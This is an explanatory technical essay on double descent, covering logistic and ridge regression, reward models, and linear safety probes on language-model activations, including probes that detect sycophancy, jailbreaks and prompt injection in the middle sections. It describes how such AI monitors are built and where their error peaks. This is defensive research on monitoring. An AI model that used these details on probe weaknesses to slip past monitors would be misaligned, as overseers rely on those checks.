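With logistic loss, the error stays below the ceiling whenever the labels carry some signal. A separating boundary does not have to give each example an exact score, so it does not need the huge corrections along weak directions that ruin the least-squares fit. Its weights grow without limit, but their direction stays partly aligned with the true one. This growth makes the classifier overconfident, which a later section on calibration discusses.

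The formula of Deng and colleagues gives the test error at the logistic threshold. At the minimising t, the derivative is zero, so E[min(0, H + tV)·V] = 0. The minimum, which is the value of p/n at the threshold, therefore equals E[min(0, H + tV)·H]. Integration by parts turns this into the probability that H + tV is negative, which is also their expression for the test error at the threshold. The test error at the threshold is therefore p/n, provided that the test labels are as noisy as the training labels.

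Huang and Yang derive the same threshold for any labelling rule in which a higher true score makes a positive label more likely, so we can add label noise directly. Suppose the correct labels follow a linear rule exactly and annotators flip a fixed share of them at random. The results below are for a probe with 3,584 weights.

| Labels flipped | Labels at the threshold | Test error there, on correct labels |
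|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,168 | 50% |
| 20% | 8,600 | 36% |
| 10% | 10,700 | 29% |
| 5% | 13,700 | 24% |
| 1% | 24,000 | 14% |

If no labels are flipped, the data are separable at any sample size and there is no threshold. Cleaner labels move the threshold to larger samples and lower the error there, but even with only 1% of labels wrong, an unpenalised probe has a 14% error rate on a task that a linear classifier could do perfectly. A team that tests on equally noisy labels would measure 15%.

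These figures assume training to convergence, which is unrealistic because the weights grow only logarithmically. Stopping earlier gives a different and often better classifier.

### Linear reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons, but in its simplest form the mathematics is the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design: a language model with a small linear layer on its final hidden state, which turns that state into a single score. Suppose that we train only this layer. The score is then r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is the hidden state for prompt x and response y, and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

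P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(w·z), with z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻).

The training loss for one comparison is log(1 + e^(−w·z)), which is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, with the label always +1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) dates the use of weighted features in Bradley-Terry models to 1973 and their treatment as logistic regression to 1988. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe reward models as Bradley-Terry models in which a learned function of the prompt and response gives the score.

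With preference data, interpolation means giving the preferred response the higher score in every recorded comparison. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) analyses the classical version, which has a separate strength for each competitor and no features. It cites Ford's 1957 result that the estimated strengths are finite unless the competitors can be split into two groups, one of which won every game against the other. An unbeaten team, for instance, gets an infinite strength for the same reason that a classifier's weights grow without limit on separable data.

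Preferences can also contradict each other, and then no model of this kind can fit them all, whatever its size. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the three differences z sum to zero, so the three values of w·z also sum to zero and cannot all be positive. The same problem arises when two annotators disagree about the same pair. A data set with such contradictions has no interpolation threshold. These contradictions cannot arise if every response appears in just one comparison, and disagreement between annotators then enters as ordinary label noise.

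The results on logistic regression should carry over to data of this second kind. This is a deduction that assumes the differences z are roughly Gaussian and independent between comparisons. A linear reward model with 3,584 weights would then fit up to about 7,168 purely random preferences, and more if the preferences follow a pattern. The effective number of weights may be smaller, because any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of z.

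Preference labels can be very noisy. In an experiment with simulated annotators, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. The logistic data model of Deng and colleagues has the same kind of noise, concentrated on pairs with similar scores. At that noise level, their formula puts the threshold at about 2.25 comparisons per weight, or about 8,000 comparisons for our reward model. At the threshold, the reward model would mispredict about 45% of new comparisons, compared with 34% for a model that used the true scores. With 300,000 comparisons, a model would need many more trainable weights than our linear layer has to come near the threshold.

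## How regularisation, early stopping and compression remove the peak

The peaks described so far occur in models that fit their labels as closely as they can. Ordinary training often produces a looser fit, because developers penalise large weights, end training early or give the classifier fewer input features. Each of these methods makes the fit depend less on directions in which the training inputs hardly vary.

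### What a ridge penalty does

Ridge regression chooses the weights b that minimise

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

the squared training error plus λ times the squared length of the weights. In terms of the singular values of X, the solution is

β̂ = Σ s_k/(s_k² + λ) (u_k·y) v_k.

Ridge regression differs from least squares only in replacing 1/s with s/(s² + λ). The two are nearly equal when s² is much larger than λ. As s approaches zero, 1/s grows without limit, while s/(s² + λ) falls to zero. The largest value of s/(s² + λ) is 1/(2√λ), so with λ = 25 the fit never multiplies noise by more than 0.1, however close the number of examples is to the number of weights.

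The penalty also removes signal, because the fit recovers only a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the true weight along each direction. In the earlier regression with two examples and two weights, an error of 0.1 in one label moved the second weight by 1. With λ = 0.1, the same error moves it by only 0.05, but even with correct labels the second weight would be about 0.10, when its true value is 1. A good penalty balances the error from noisy labels against the error from shrinking the true weights.

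With logistic loss, as in the penalised single-layer probes of Wu and Wei, the penalty also keeps the weights finite on separable data, because lengthening the weight vector beyond some point increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss. The exact results below are for squared loss.

### The best penalty

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, calculate the best balance under strong assumptions: Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, a linear true relation, and noise of the same variance on every example. Averaged over training sets, a direction with singular value s adds

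(λ²r²/p + σ²s²)/(s² + λ)²

to the excess error. The first term is lost signal and the second is amplified noise. The sum is smallest at λ = pσ²/r², whatever the value of s, so one penalty is best for every direction and therefore for any number of examples. With that penalty, the direction's contribution becomes

σ²/(s² + pσ²/r²),

which falls as s rises. Adding an example to X never lowers any of its singular values, so it cannot raise the expected error. An unpenalised fit relies fully on each new direction, however weak, whereas the penalised fit uses a weak one cautiously.

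The proof covers every finite n and p and every set of true weights. A direction with no data adds r²/p to the error, its share of the signal, so the total never exceeds r², which is the error from always predicting zero. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that the error never rises with more data if the penalty is larger than the best one.

They have a similar result for model size. Each model is trained on a random projection of the inputs, and larger models use more dimensions. If we tune the penalty separately for each size, a larger model is never worse on average. The best penalty falls as the model grows, because the omitted inputs act as noise and a larger model omits less.

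### The example with 100 weights

In the running example, with p = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the best penalty is 25, which the table compares with others. The column without a penalty uses the exact formula given earlier, and the other columns use a large-sample formula that Hastie and colleagues derive for any penalty.

| Examples (n) | No penalty | λ = 0.25 | λ = 2.5 | λ = 25 (best) | λ = 250 |
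|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 100 | infinite | 2.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 1.71 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

With the best penalty, the error does not peak at 100 examples. It is 0.39 there, and an unpenalised model would need about 165 examples to match it.

A penalty ten times too small leaves a low hump, with the error rising from 0.69 at 60 examples to 0.76 at about 95. A penalty a hundred times too small leaves a high peak, where the error is more than twice that of a model that always predicts zero. A penalty ten times too large produces no peak, but at 200 examples it is worse than no penalty.

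Developers don't know r² and σ² in advance, so they have to find the penalty by testing. One method is leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model n times, each time leaving out one example and testing the model on it. Hastie and colleagues prove that in large samples the penalty chosen this way gives the same error as the best possible penalty.

### When inputs do not vary equally

The assumption of equal variance does not hold for activations. Nakkiran and colleagues simulate a regression with 30 inputs, 15 of which have ten times the variance of the rest. Without a penalty, the error peaks at about 15 examples and again at 30. A tuned penalty removes both peaks, but the best penalty now depends on the number of examples.

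Earlier work could not prove that a tuned ridge penalty always removes the peak for Gaussian inputs of unequal variance. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) cites a 2023 proof by Patil and Du that it does in large samples, even if the true relationship is not linear.

Even with the best-tuned penalty, error can rise with more data when some labels are much noisier than others. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case in which 98% of examples have the input (1, 0) and the label 1, and the rest have the input (0, 1) and a label of 20 or −20 at random. The error rises from about 8.16 with one training example to 8.18 with two, because the same penalty applies to both a clean direction and a very noisy one. The effect is tiny, but safety labels might have the same structure if annotators agree about most topics and disagree badly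 about a few.

The penalty can also remove the peak in a classification task. Nakkiran and colleagues pass images of clothing through fixed random units and train only the output weights, using squared loss. With a weak penalty, the classification error peaks as they add images to a model with 500 units, and also as they add units to a model trained on 500 images. The best penalty removes both peaks. In their convolutional networks, no single penalty is best at every size.

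A tuned penalty can reverse the earlier advice on choosing a classifier's size. Hastie and colleagues consider models in which each added input carries less signal than the one before, and find that error with the best-tuned penalty is lowest near p = n, where error without a penalty is highest. In one of their cases, with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, their formulas for the tuned penalty give an excess error of 3.46 at p = n/2, 3.24 at p = n and 3.54 at p = 2n.

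Misiakiewicz and Montanari conclude that double descent results from too little regularisation and is not an intrinsic statistical phenomenon. They examine the earlier model, in which each input is a noisy measurement of a few hidden quantities, and find that the best penalty shrinks to zero when inputs far outnumber examples, because the noise in the inputs already shrinks the weights. A probe well past the threshold may therefore need very little explicit penalty, while one near the threshold needs a substantial one.

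### Ending training early

Gradient descent learns slowly along the weak directions that cause the peak. Let t be the training time, the step size times the number of steps. Starting from zero weights and using small steps, training recovers a fraction 1 − exp(−ts²/n) of the least-squares weight along a direction with singular value s. Ridge regression recovers a fraction s²/(s² + λ). Both fractions are close to 1 for strong directions and close to 0 for weak ones, and they behave similarly if λ = n/t.

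Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, with this matching, early stopping's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs and any stopping time. When both methods are optimally tuned and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge. In the running example with 100 examples, stopping at the best time would therefore give an excess error between 0.39 and about 0.48.

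The best stopping time is roughly t = 4, the counterpart of λ = 25, and the full peak appears much later. The smallest singular value of a 100-by-100 Gaussian matrix is typically about 0.05, so learning most of the least-squares weight along the corresponding direction takes a t of more than 30,000.

*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu and Flanigan, 2023) tests how much this matters in practice. Its main experiments train the output weights of random-feature models on small sets of handwritten digits, without added label noise, weight penalties or early stopping. Training defaults to 1,000 passes through the data in batches of 32, which produces a clear peak where the number of features equals the number of examples.

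Liu and Flanigan then slow the training down. A smaller learning rate, a learning rate that decays quickly, or a batch size of 256 or more reduces or removes the peak. In each case the training loss at the threshold remains higher than with the default settings. Models with more than three times as many features as examples have almost the same test error at a low learning rate as at a high one. Training the slow versions for ten times as many steps brings the peak back. Two-layer networks behave the same way.

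Models at the threshold classify every training image correctly after about 50 passes, but the peak takes at least 200 passes to appear, as the loss continues to fall. A developer who stops training soon after the training error reaches zero would therefore avoid the peak.

Liu and Flanigan conclude that double descent is unlikely to be a problem for classifiers in practice. Developers choose their settings using validation data, and they rarely continue training long after a model has fitted its training set. In their experiments, recovering the peak usually took 200 to 400 times as much training as reaching zero training error.

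This argument applies well to large networks, where extra training is expensive, but less well to linear probes. A direct solver can fit a small linear probe to a very low loss without thousands of passes over the data. When Liu and Flanigan used such solvers, the error at the peak approached that of random guessing, even with a penalty of 10⁻⁸ for numerical stability. They report this for logistic regression too, a worse result than the Gaussian theory predicts when labels carry signal. A probe fitted this way needs a larger penalty, because its training does not stop early.

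### Compressing the inputs

Developers can also avoid the threshold by giving the classifier fewer input features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data varies most. It needs no labels, so a safety team could run it on ordinary traffic and then train a probe on only the first m components.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate the error of this procedure when the number of inputs, the number of unlabelled examples and the number of labelled examples are all large. They assume Gaussian inputs with one direction of extra variance. The error contains a variance term equal to the noise, including any signal that compression hides from the classifier, multiplied by

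- m/(n − m) for m below n, and
- n/(m − n) for m above n,

where n is the number of labelled examples. Compression therefore does not abolish the peak but moves it to m = n, and the developer controls m. For a probe with 3,584 activations and 3,584 labels, the factor is infinite with every component and about 0.11 with 350.

PCA loses any signal in the directions it discards. It ranks directions by how much the inputs vary along them, which may have little to do with harm. It also needs enough unlabelled data. Suppose each example has 3,584 activations and one direction has three times the variance of the others. By the formula of Njaradi and colleagues, the first principal component contains no information about that direction until there are about 900 unlabelled examples.

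The best number of components to keep, m, therefore depends on the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data. When both are scarce, keeping all the components is better, because PCA cannot identify the useful ones. When unlabelled data is plentiful but labels are few, as is usually the case for a team building a probe for a new kind of harm, strong compression is best. With many labels, the probe can learn from nearly all the components, so compression helps little. Fewer components are also better when the labels are noisier or the task depends mainly on the high-variance directions.

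Njaradi and colleagues find much the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They compress the last-token activations and train linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labels, probes on later checkpoints do best with stronger compression, which keeps fewer components. With many more labels, accuracy keeps improving with more components. With only about 100 labels, the best number of components is high again. They attribute this to the task signal lying largely outside the main directions of variation.

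The pattern was similar on nine language tasks and in models with 70 and 410 million parameters. Corrupting the training labels lowered the best number of components, as predicted. These results support choosing m on validation data, but they are weaker evidence about the peak, because the two models have activation vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers. A linear probe trained on 2,000 labels therefore cannot reach m = n, even if it keeps every component.

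### Choosing the penalty for data met in use

A default penalty may be far from the best one. Multiplying every activation by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by a hundred, because the weights can be ten times smaller and still give the same scores. In the running example, a penalty of 25 would act like one of 0.25, and the error at 100 examples would rise from 0.39 to 2.40. A team that moves a probe to a new language model should therefore tune the penalty again, since the new activations may have a different scale. Patil and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed penalty, more data increases the error at some noise levels, even if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

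Tuning can also go wrong if the validation data differ from the data the classifier is later used on. Patil and colleagues train ridge regression to predict the value of a handwritten digit, then remove some digits from the test data. The best penalty falls from 1.03 with all digits to 0.48 without the fours, 0 without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours. A negative penalty makes the weights larger, undoing some of the shrinkage that limited data already causes.

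If the true weights have no preferred direction, a change in the inputs alone leaves the best penalty unchanged. A change in how labels depend on inputs can alter it, even when there are more examples than weights. In one of their cases, the true weights are twice as large in the test data as in the training data, and the best penalty is negative because any shrinkage makes the predictions worse.

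Patil and colleagues prove that with the best penalty for the test data, the error still falls steadily as training data are added, no matter how the training and test distributions differ. But they use the test distribution to find that penalty. A safety team can do something similar for attacks it has collected, by including them in its validation set, but not for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

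## Linear probes on a language model's activations

A linear probe on one layer has one weight for each activation, so its parameter count is the width of the model's activation vector. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, this width ranges from 896 in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. Researchers often train probes on a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples, close to the numbers at which the linear theory predicts a peak in test error.

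### How many labels probes get

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) trained truth probes on Llama-2-13B's activations with plain logistic regression. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, and the training set had about 2,400 statements about cities, half of them negated. With about twice as many weights as training examples, perfect training accuracy is no evidence that a probe has found a representation of truth.

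Readers on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, asked why some of these probes scored below 50% on held-out statements. The likely cause was the split between training and test data. Suppose the data contain five true and five false statements about India. If most of the true ones land in the training set and most of the false ones in the test set, a probe that learns to associate India with truth will get the false ones wrong. A probe with so many weights can easily fit such accidental patterns, but this is not double descent, because the error comes from the split and not from a particular ratio of labels to weights. A follow-up experiment used 10,000 examples of a different task, which is still slightly below the threshold of 10,240 (two per weight) for random labels at this width.

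Other recent probes are in a similar range. *Before the Choice* (2026) trains a probe that takes 5,376 activations as input on 2,625 cases. In a follow-up in the same paper, the probe's score rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and then 0.75 as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 and then 852 cases, all well below the width. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains a probe for factual correctness on 2,000 questions and reports that training on 1,000 worked almost as well. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set of 86,800 prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, more than ten times the width of any layer it probes. A team that keeps adding labelled examples to a small data set would cross the threshold somewhere between these sizes.

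### Probes with 32 to a million labels

Wu and Wei had to build their own data to measure probes on both sides of the threshold. On 14 public safety data sets, a classifier based only on which words occur had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe trained on only 32 labels reached at least 0.90 on seven of them, which leaves little room for a later peak. None of the 14 provided more than 31,623 labels for training a probe.

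The new data consist of minimal pairs, which are two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. There are six tasks:

- *Truth*: is a short factual statement true? One pair says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or in the Marine Corps.
- *Sycophancy*: is the assistant agreeing with a false claim by the user?
- *Policy violation*: does a piece of content break the policy clause shown with it?
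- *General harm*: does a request ask for something harmful?
- *Jailbreak*: is a request harmful when it sits inside text meant to make a model comply?
- *Prompt injection*: is an instruction harmful when it arrives in data that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail?

Each task has up to a million training labels and a fixed test set of 36,000 examples. The researchers probed 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labels, each about 3.2 times the last, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

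They compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the final token of the prompt. For every seed, they fitted it with eight L2 penalties from 10⁻⁴ to 10³ at several depths in the model, and kept one combination of penalty and depth. The CC++ probe, named after Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, reads all layers and scores every token. It smooths these scores along the text and uses the highest smoothed value as the score for the whole example.

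### Two laws for probe error

With a million labels, the error of a CC++ probe falls as a power law in the size of the language model:

E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where E is 1 minus AUROC and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. On *Truth* with Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model multiplies the error by 0.86. Across the five families, the factor on this task runs from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3.

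With fewer labels, the error lies between 0.5, which is guessing, and this floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is a constant that Wu and Wei fit for each task and family. The fraction is 1 with no labels and one half when D = B/√N, the half-way point. For the 7-billion model (7B for short) on *Truth*, 10,000 labels leave 11% of the distance, which gives an error of 0.14.

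| Task (CC++, Qwen2.5) | A | α | B | Typical miss | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.030 | 0.115 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 0.030 | 0.088 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.040 | 0.122 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.025 | 0.060 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 0.045 | 0.098 |

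The last two columns give the root-mean-square and maximum distance between the law and the measured errors. The last-token probe improves more gradually, so its law has an extra constant g that flattens the curve. The fraction becomes B^g/(B^g + (D√N)^g), with B = 304 and g = 0.61 on *Truth* with Qwen2.5.

Deployed probes use cut-offs that raise few false alarms, so Wu and Wei also refitted the laws to the miss rate, the share of label-1 examples that a probe fails to flag, at cut-offs that flag 1% or 0.1% of other examples. Guessing misses 99% or 99.9% of label-1 examples at these cut-offs. For CC++ on four tasks, the laws typically differed from the measured miss rates by 0.022 to 0.058 at the 1% cut-off and by 0.011 to 0.033 at the 0.1% cut-off. For probe error on the same probes, the typical difference was 0.024 to 0.036, so the laws fit about equally well at these cut-offs.

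These laws can only fall as labels increase, so fitting one to the data assumes that there is no peak. A good overall fit does not rule one out. On *Truth*, Qwen2.5 contributes 70 measurements for each kind of probe. If a threshold effect made one of them 0.05 too high, it would account for only 4% of the CC++ law's squared error on those measurements. Finding a peak therefore requires checking the measurements where the theory predicts one.

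### The last-token probe at its threshold

The table gives the number of weights and the half-way point of both probes on *Truth*.

| Qwen2.5 model | Last-token weights | Last-token half-way point | CC++ weights | CC++ half-way point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 labels | 21,504 | 8,177 labels |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 395 | 43,008 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 127 | 73,728 | 975 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 100,352 | 2,132 |
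| 14B | 5,120 | 65 | 245,760 | 846 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 63 | 327,680 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 655,360 | 243 |

Every last-token curve crosses its threshold. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error is roughly 0.26 at 0.5B, 0.12 at 7B and 0.065 at 72B. If harmful and harmless activations formed two round Gaussian clouds that overlapped enough to give these errors, the formula of Deng and colleagues would put the thresholds at about 2,000, 11,000 and 33,000 labels. The 7B and 72B values are close to 10,000 and 31,623, two of the label counts in the study.

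In the same Gaussian model, a 7B probe without a penalty would have an error of about 0.26 at its threshold, whereas the fitted law gives 0.14 at 10,000 labels. The penalty accounts for only part of the difference, since even the best possible linear probe in the Gaussian model would have an error of about 0.17. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a tuned penalty removes the peak in some linear regressions, and the penalty for these probes can be tuned across seven orders of magnitude. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary regularisation may also be why scaling studies of language models show no double descent.

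The remaining difference suggests that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. With 99 labels, the 7B probe's error has fallen halfway to its floor, to about 0.31. If the activations varied equally in all 3,584 directions, the best possible linear probe would still have an error of about 0.44 with that many labels. It would match the measured probe only if there were about 300 such directions. This rough calculation agrees with the finding by Njaradi and colleagues that a probe can often discard most of its input directions. The activation width may therefore be a poor guide to the number of labels at which an unpenalised probe would do worst.

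The half-way points fall as the number of weights rises. They would rise too if the width set the number of labels a probe needs. When Wu and Wei replaced √N in their law with a power of the width, it fit almost as well, because wider models are also larger. In both versions, a probe on a wider model needs fewer labels. Better activations evidently outweigh any disadvantage of having more weights to fit, at least when the fit includes a penalty.

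For logistic loss, the Gaussian model predicts slow improvement and no rise even without a penalty, so the absence of a rise is weaker evidence than it seems. The last-token probe improves more gradually than CC++, but this could have other causes, such as weak directions that become useful only with many labels.

The researchers also tested the claim more directly by enlarging the classifier while keeping the language model and the data the same. They replaced the linear probe with a small neural network of 16, 64 or 256 hidden units and trained it on a million labels. For the 7B language model, the largest network has about 918,000 parameters, close to one per label. On average over 13 models, the three networks changed AUROC by −0.003, −0.004 and −0.001, with a spread of about 0.01 between models. If the largest network's error peaked near one parameter per label, the peak was too small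 to see in this average.

Another variant uses one linear map to reduce the activations to 16 dimensions and a second to turn them into a score. At 7B, this probe has about 57,000 weights instead of 3,584, but its output is still a weighted sum of the activations, so an interpolation threshold calculated from its parameter count would be wrong by a factor of 16. Its AUROC stayed within 0.016 of the ordinary probe's at every model size and number of labels.

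### The CC++ probe at 100,000 labels

At 7B, the CC++ probe has 100,352 weights, and one of the measurements uses 100,000 labels. With squared loss and independent examples, the error would peak at almost exactly this number of labels. The fitted law gives an error of 0.10 there. The measured error reaches 0.15 at about 16,000 labels and stays above 0.10 even with a million. It is therefore above the law's value at 100,000 labels, but it is also above the law's value at a million.

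Wu and Wei also give the difference between the two probes at each number of labels, rounded to two decimals. At 7B, CC++ first leads at 31,623 labels, by less than 0.005. It appears to fall behind by 0.01 at 100,000 labels, then leads by 0.01 from 316,228 labels on. If the last-token probe improved as its own law predicts, the CC++ probe's error stayed level or rose by about 0.01 between 31,623 and 100,000 labels. The claim predicts this pattern at this number of labels for squared loss.

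The coincidence is weak evidence of double descent. CC++ uses a logistic loss, for which even random labels stay separable up to about two labels per weight. The Gaussian formula would put the 7B threshold at about 330,000 labels, where CC++ is ahead. The 32B model has 327,680 weights and was measured at a similar number of labels, 316,228, but CC++ stays ahead there and at every other number of labels from 10,000 up. A change of 0.01 in a single curve with three seeds could also be chance.

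The number of constraints on a CC++ probe also differs from the number of labels. In training, the probe averages its token scores over windows of 16 tokens, and the loss covers every window in a text, giving more weight to those with high scores. A harmless text needs a low score in every window, so its one label imposes many constraints, while a harmful text needs a high score in only one window, anywhere in the text. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so each adds much less than a full constraint.

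Minimal pairs complicate the count further. An activation depends only on the text up to its own token, so the two examples in a pair have identical activations until the first word that differs. Windows from this shared part appear in training with both labels. The probe can fit both examples only by giving the shared windows a low score and a later window in the harmful example a high one. None of the formulas for linear models covers data like these, so the threshold could be found only from the training error.

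CC++ training may also end too early for a peak to form. With more than 10,000 examples, it runs for two passes through the data or 12,000 steps, whichever is longer. Liu and Flanigan needed at least 200 passes to produce a peak in their random-feature models.

### Irregularities along model size

Larger models usually need fewer labels to reach the same error, but not always. Reducing the CC++ error on *Truth* to 0.20 takes 3,100 labels at 3B, 6,200 at 7B, 2,100 at 14B, 4,700 at 32B and 480 at 72B. Moving from the 3B to the 7B model doubles the number of labels needed, and someone looking for double descent might see a peak in these numbers.

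Error is high at 7B, low at 14B and high again at 32B. With a fixed number of labels, a threshold effect should instead produce a single peak as the probe grows, after which error keeps falling. These probes also have between 16 and 117 times as many weights as labels, so they are far past the threshold, and adding weights should take them further from it.

The irregularity at 7B persists with a million labels, about ten per probe weight. With that many labels, both the 7B and 32B models lie above the power law for their family. A threshold effect should fade as the number of labels moves away from the threshold.

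The number of labels a probe needs also depends on the task, although its number of weights does not. On *Jailbreak*, reaching an error of 0.15 takes 23,000 labels at 3B, 61,000 at 7B, 12,000 at 14B and 4,200 at 32B. On *Policy violation*, the number of labels needed for an error of 0.20 falls with each increase in model size. The last-token half-way points on *Truth* also fall with each increase, so the activations of these models contain the information in a form that a linear probe can learn from few labels.

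Something about how CC++ uses these two models seems a more likely cause. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model (28 versus 36), but this cannot explain the 32B model's result, since that model has 64. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports a similar irregularity. Probes on larger models often need fewer positive examples, but the trend is "not perfectly monotonic".

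### Light penalties and noisy labels

Every last-token probe in Wu and Wei's study has a penalty that shrinks its weights. For CC++, weight decay has the same effect, and although the choices include zero, the short training still limits the weights. The study therefore shows how tuned probes behave near the threshold, but not how untuned ones do. Its label counts are also widely spaced. At 7B, it has no measurements between 3,162 and 10,000 labels, so the data would not show a narrow peak at 5,000.

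Most of the labels are fairly clean. The *Truth* labels come from a table of facts. On *General harm*, an automated check flagged 5.3% of the pairs as doubtful, and the researchers kept them. Only *Policy violation*, which mixes human votes with labels from language models, is likely to be much noisier. Noise can still arise when the labels are clean. The last-token probe at 7B has an error of 0.12 on *Truth* even with a million labels, and the part of the labels that the probe cannot predict acts as noise.

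Tuning the penalty is common in current research. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to 1,319 mathematics questions and chooses among the same eight penalties by cross-validation. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters by training logistic probes on every layer of six models for six classification tasks, once with a tuned penalty and once with λ = 1/n on the average loss over n examples. The untuned penalty is equivalent to adding half the squared length of the weights to the total loss, which is the default in the widely used library scikit-learn. Probes that researchers describe as plain logistic regression may well have this penalty.

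Tuning raised accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 percentage points on average. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, the gain was 5.9 points. Sorted by activation width, the accuracies averaged over all layers are:

| Model | Width | Default penalty | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 68.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
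| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 66.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 71.0% | 77.4% |

With the default penalty, accuracy falls at every step up to a width of 5,120 and then rises. This is the shape of double descent, and the closest any of these studies comes to showing a peak in the error of probes. With the tuned penalty, accuracy rises almost throughout. Annotators also often disagree about hate speech, so the labels are probably noisy, as a peak requires.

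The evidence is thin because the six models come from three families and differ in much more than width, and the rise at the end depends on a single model. Within Qwen2.5, where the comparison is fairest, the default probe loses 2.4 points between 3B and 32B while the tuned probe gains 3.1. On the other five tasks, the default probe improves as Qwen2.5 grows. Attributing the HateXplain result to the interpolation threshold would require checking that the training error reaches zero near a width of 5,120 and that the dip deepens without the penalty.

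The tuned probes show that the 32B model's activations contain more information about hate speech than the 3B model's. But a team that moved a hate-speech probe from the 3B to the 32B model and kept the default penalty would see it get worse, and might wrongly conclude that the larger model's activations contain less.

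## Double descent in neural networks trained from scratch

Unlike a linear probe, a neural network trained from scratch learns its own features, and no exact formula gives its test error. The evidence for a peak in such networks comes from experiments, mostly on small images.

### The first network experiments

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed double descent as a general pattern. They wanted to explain why practitioners got good results from large networks with zero training error, even though textbooks warned that such models generalise poorly.

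Their clearest curve comes from a linear model trained with squared loss on random features of 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error peaks at 10,000 features, where the classifier has no predictive ability. With more features, it becomes more accurate than the best model below the threshold.

When every weight in a network with one hidden layer is trained on 4,000 images of digits, the test error peaks at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, and squared loss sets a target for each output on each image, for a total of 40,000 targets. The interpolation threshold in this experiment is therefore the number of examples times the number of outputs. By this rule, a safety classifier that outputs a single score would have its threshold at about one parameter per label, although logistic loss can move it.

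The researchers applied the same rule to ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes. A network might need a billion parameters to interpolate it, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time, so those networks would still be on the classical U-shaped curve.

A weakness of the MNIST experiment is that the training procedure changes at the threshold. Networks below it started from the trained weights of a smaller network and stopped training once they classified every image correctly. Networks above it started from random weights and trained for 6,000 passes through the data. When networks of every size started from random weights, the results varied more between runs, although Belkin and colleagues describe the double descent as still clearly discernible.

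They also warn that the peak is narrow. A study that tests only a few network sizes may miss it and give the impression that larger networks are always better.

### Peaks across size, training time and data

In *Deep Double Descent*, the paper behind the OpenAI results mentioned earlier, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested much deeper networks. In one set of experiments, they trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, at widths up to the usual 64 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data.

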